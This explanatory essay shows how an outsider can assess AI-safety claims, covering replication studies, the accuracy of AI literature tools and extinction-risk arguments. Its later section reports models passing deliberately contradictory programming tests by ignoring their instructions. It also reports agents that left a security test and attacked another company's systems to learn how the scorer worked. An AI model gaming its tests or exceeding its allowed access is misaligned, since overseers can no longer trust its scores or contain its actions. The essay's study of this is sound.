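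For each of 100 papers, SCORE also had at least five analysts reanalyse the original data using methods they considered reasonable, and 74% of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion. Reanalysis requires data, which were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. An outsider can see in a minute whether a paper shares its data and code. When both were available, other researchers could reproduce the numbers at least approximately for 91% of papers, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing both is a useful sign of care, but a study with reproducible numbers can still be wrong.

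An outsider could try an attribution check on the Center for Open Science's report that people predicted the replications with success rates of 76% and 78%, using two different methods. The abstract of the preprint, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, gives median accuracies of 73% for a prediction market, in which people bet on the outcomes, and 68% for structured group discussion. The 76% and 78% are the highest values it reports. The press release says its figures come from the best-performing metric, so it isn't exactly wrong, but someone who read only the press release would be somewhat too impressed. According to the preprint, the test also used only 37 replications, so chance alone could move either method's figure by about 15 percentage points.

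Expertise seems to matter less than one might expect. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), another part of SCORE, compared people with little experience of evaluating research with people who had much more. Both groups used structured discussion, and the beginners classified 69% of 29 claims correctly while the experienced group classified 61% correctly. But 19 of the 29 claims replicated, so predicting that every claim would replicate would have scored 66%. The beginners beat that score by about one claim, and the experienced group fell below it. Both groups' estimates were only weakly related to whether the claims replicated.

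SCORE's automated methods did no better. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but couldn't tell claims that were replicable from ones that weren't.

Quick judgements are therefore a reasonable way to decide which claims to check first, but a poor substitute for checking them. They are weaker still for AI safety, because all these tests concerned social science, where participants could draw on a lifetime's experience of how people behave. Nobody has such experience with superhuman AI. The Center for Open Science also reports that SCORE's different measures of credibility were only weakly related to each other, so a general shortcut is unlikely.

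### Can AI tools do the reading?

An outsider with twenty hours will probably ask a language model for help. AI tools now search for papers, sort them, extract facts and write long reports with citations, but they do some of these jobs much better than others.

Sorting papers by relevance is one of the more successful uses of language models. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports tests of otto-SR, a system for producing systematic reviews. In five reviews with 32,357 candidate papers, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant papers and correctly rejected 97.9% of the others, while the human reviewers found 81.7% and rejected 98.1%. It also extracted data more accurately (93.1% against 79.7%), and it reproduced and updated twelve medical reviews in two days.

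These are the developers' own figures, and UBC Wiki describes otto-SR as a company's product that runs on OpenAI's models. Even a tool with good percentages can leave a lot of irrelevant papers to sort out. If 20 papers out of 1,000 are relevant, otto-SR would find about 19 of them and also let through about 21 irrelevant ones. The human reviewers would find about 16 of the relevant papers.

Some reports of high accuracy mean very little. If only 20 papers in 1,000 are relevant, a tool that rejects everything is 98% accurate. *PARIS* (2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4 seemed to match people on some tasks until the researchers adjusted for chance agreement and for this kind of imbalance. Another evaluation tested 18 language models on three reviews. The tools saved one reviewer between 33% and 93% of the work, depending heavily on how the researchers worded the selection criteria.

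Extracting facts gets much harder when the question requires judgement. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) tried two ways of having a model extract information from ten sources. Their accuracy was 83.3% and 100% for simple citation details, but 9.6% and 15.8% for complex or subjective items. The test was small, and the researchers think the open-ended questions contributed to the poor results. But some of the questions an outsider most needs to answer are also open-ended, such as "what does this argument assume?"

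Invented references used to be very common. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an early study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's didn't exist. Many combined a real author with a made-up title, which makes them hard to spot. OpenScholar, a tool for summarising research built by Ai2 and the University of Washington, addresses this by searching 45 million open-access papers before it answers. Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) reports that OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, whereas GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations.

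GPT-4o was already an old model when that comparison appeared, and OpenScholar beat it by only 6.1% on the correctness of its answers. OpenScholar's developers say such systems can't fully automate the job, and its collection of papers leaves out AI-safety books and forum posts. But anyone can inspect the model, the data and the search index, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature*.

More recent commercial tools invent fewer sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real pages.

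Deep-research agents, which carry out long searches and write detailed reports, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with web search. Almost all of that difference came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%. Google's agent also gave the most sources, 113 per question, so a long list of links is no sign of quality. In a separate test of three models across 32 subjects, theology had the highest share of dead links (11.4%) and business the lowest (5.4%).

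Rao and colleagues also gave three models a small program that checks whether an address works. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, but the program couldn't classify about a fifth of the addresses for two of them. The companies have since released newer models, so current error rates may be lower.

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that earlier research has found this problem and that each claim therefore needs checking against its source. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) presents a way to automate such checks by splitting a report into pairs of claims and citations and scoring each pair. An outsider can do the same by hand for the few claims that matter, by asking the tool for the exact passage that supports each claim, opening the source, and searching for those words. If the words aren't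 there, the outsider should discard the claim until they find another source for it.

Bias from the companies' commercial interests is harder to check for. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the most popular reading tools, and much of the AI-safety literature is about their products and conduct. A tool might describe research on its own maker too favorably, or exaggerate the importance of risks its maker claims to handle well. None of the tests above measured this, but someone could by giving several tools the same papers with the company names swapped and comparing the summaries.

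Until someone does, it is sensible to use tools from at least two companies, though they may share some mistakes. The tools are much more useful for finding the best critic of an argument than for judging whether the critic is right, so they shouldn't determine what you conclude.

### A claim that the hours can settle

This procedure works well for the claim that AI models exploit flaws in the tests that score them. The claim is only that some models do this, so a few clear cases are enough to establish it, and no number of runs without such exploits would refute it.

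An outsider should spend the first hour deciding what would count as a clear case of a model exploiting a flaw in a test. Suppose a test requires a model to make a program faster and measures how long the program takes to run. A model that tampers with the clock has exploited a flaw, but one that scores well because its training data happened to contain the answers has not, although its score is just as misleading.

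The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which honest success is impossible. Researchers alter a programming test so that it contradicts the written instructions, so any model that passes must have ignored them. Leading models have done this, and AI companies have reported similar behaviour in their own products, though they had no commercial reason to invent it. Even the critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* accepts that it happens.

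A sceptic might object that the researchers set a trap. That matters if you want to know how often models cheat in ordinary use, because a test designed to tempt them will exaggerate the rate, but it doesn't matter if you only want to know whether they ever cheat. A sceptic might also object that "exploit" implies an intention the model doesn't have. You can avoid this problem by defining "exploit" as getting a high score in a way the instructions rule out, which anyone can check from a record of what the model did.

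METR's August 2026 investigation shows why the exact wording matters. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents went far outside a security test and attacked another company's systems. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The investigation is therefore strong evidence that AI agents will go to great lengths to learn how a test is scored. It is weaker evidence that they raised their scores by cheating, and anyone who cites it for that claim should acknowledge that the support is weaker.

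After several hours of this, an outsider could reasonably be more than 95% sure of the claim without having to trust any one organisation. They would know much less about how common the behaviour is. To estimate that, they would need to know how many runs it happened in and how many it could have happened in, and published examples often leave out the second number.

### A claim that they can't settle

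An outsider can't check "Misaligned AI will probably cause human extinction this century" in the same way, because no experiment can include the event and the claim depends on several premises that must all hold. Checking thirty facts wouldn't establish or refute it, although finding thirty errors would be a good reason to stop relying on whoever made them.

An outsider could still use the hours well, starting with the claim's wording. "Probably" means more than 50%. "Misaligned" excludes people who use an obedient AI to make a weapon, and "extinction" excludes a future in which people survive without any power. Most of the numbers people quote for this claim cover something broader and are still far below 50%. The AI Impacts median of 10% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The experts in the forecasting tournament gave 3% for extinction by 2100. Yudkowsky and Soares hold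 something like the claim as written, but an outsider who checks the attributions will find that most worried experts don't.

A random sample of safety papers would teach you something about the quality of safety research, but almost nothing about the case for extinction. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's set, only 28 were on the four topics closest to catastrophe, so a random sample of 30 would include none of them about two times in three. It would be better to check 15 randomly chosen factual claims from each of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. If all 15 from one of them were correct, its error rate would probably be below about 18%, which is a loose bound but tight enough to identify a careless writer.

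An outsider could then trace the key citations to see which premises have evidence behind them. There is plenty of evidence, including the experiments on cheating, that training can produce behaviour its designers didn't want, but the premise that such an AI could defeat all of humanity rests mostly on analogy and theory. An outsider could also find out which future results the two camps say would change their minds, and adopt one or two as their own tests.

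The note at the end of hour 20 might read: "I put the probability at 3%. I accept that training can produce unwanted goals, but I doubt that they would usually be lethal. I would raise it to 10% if experiments showed that models which behave well in tests often act against people once they believe nobody can correct them. I would lower it to 1% if much more capable models passed such experiments for several years. I will look again in October 2027." The writer can also check that these numbers fit together. If the estimate will move to either 10% or 1%, then 3% today implies about a 22% chance of the alarming result. If that seems much too high or too low, one of the other figures needs to change.
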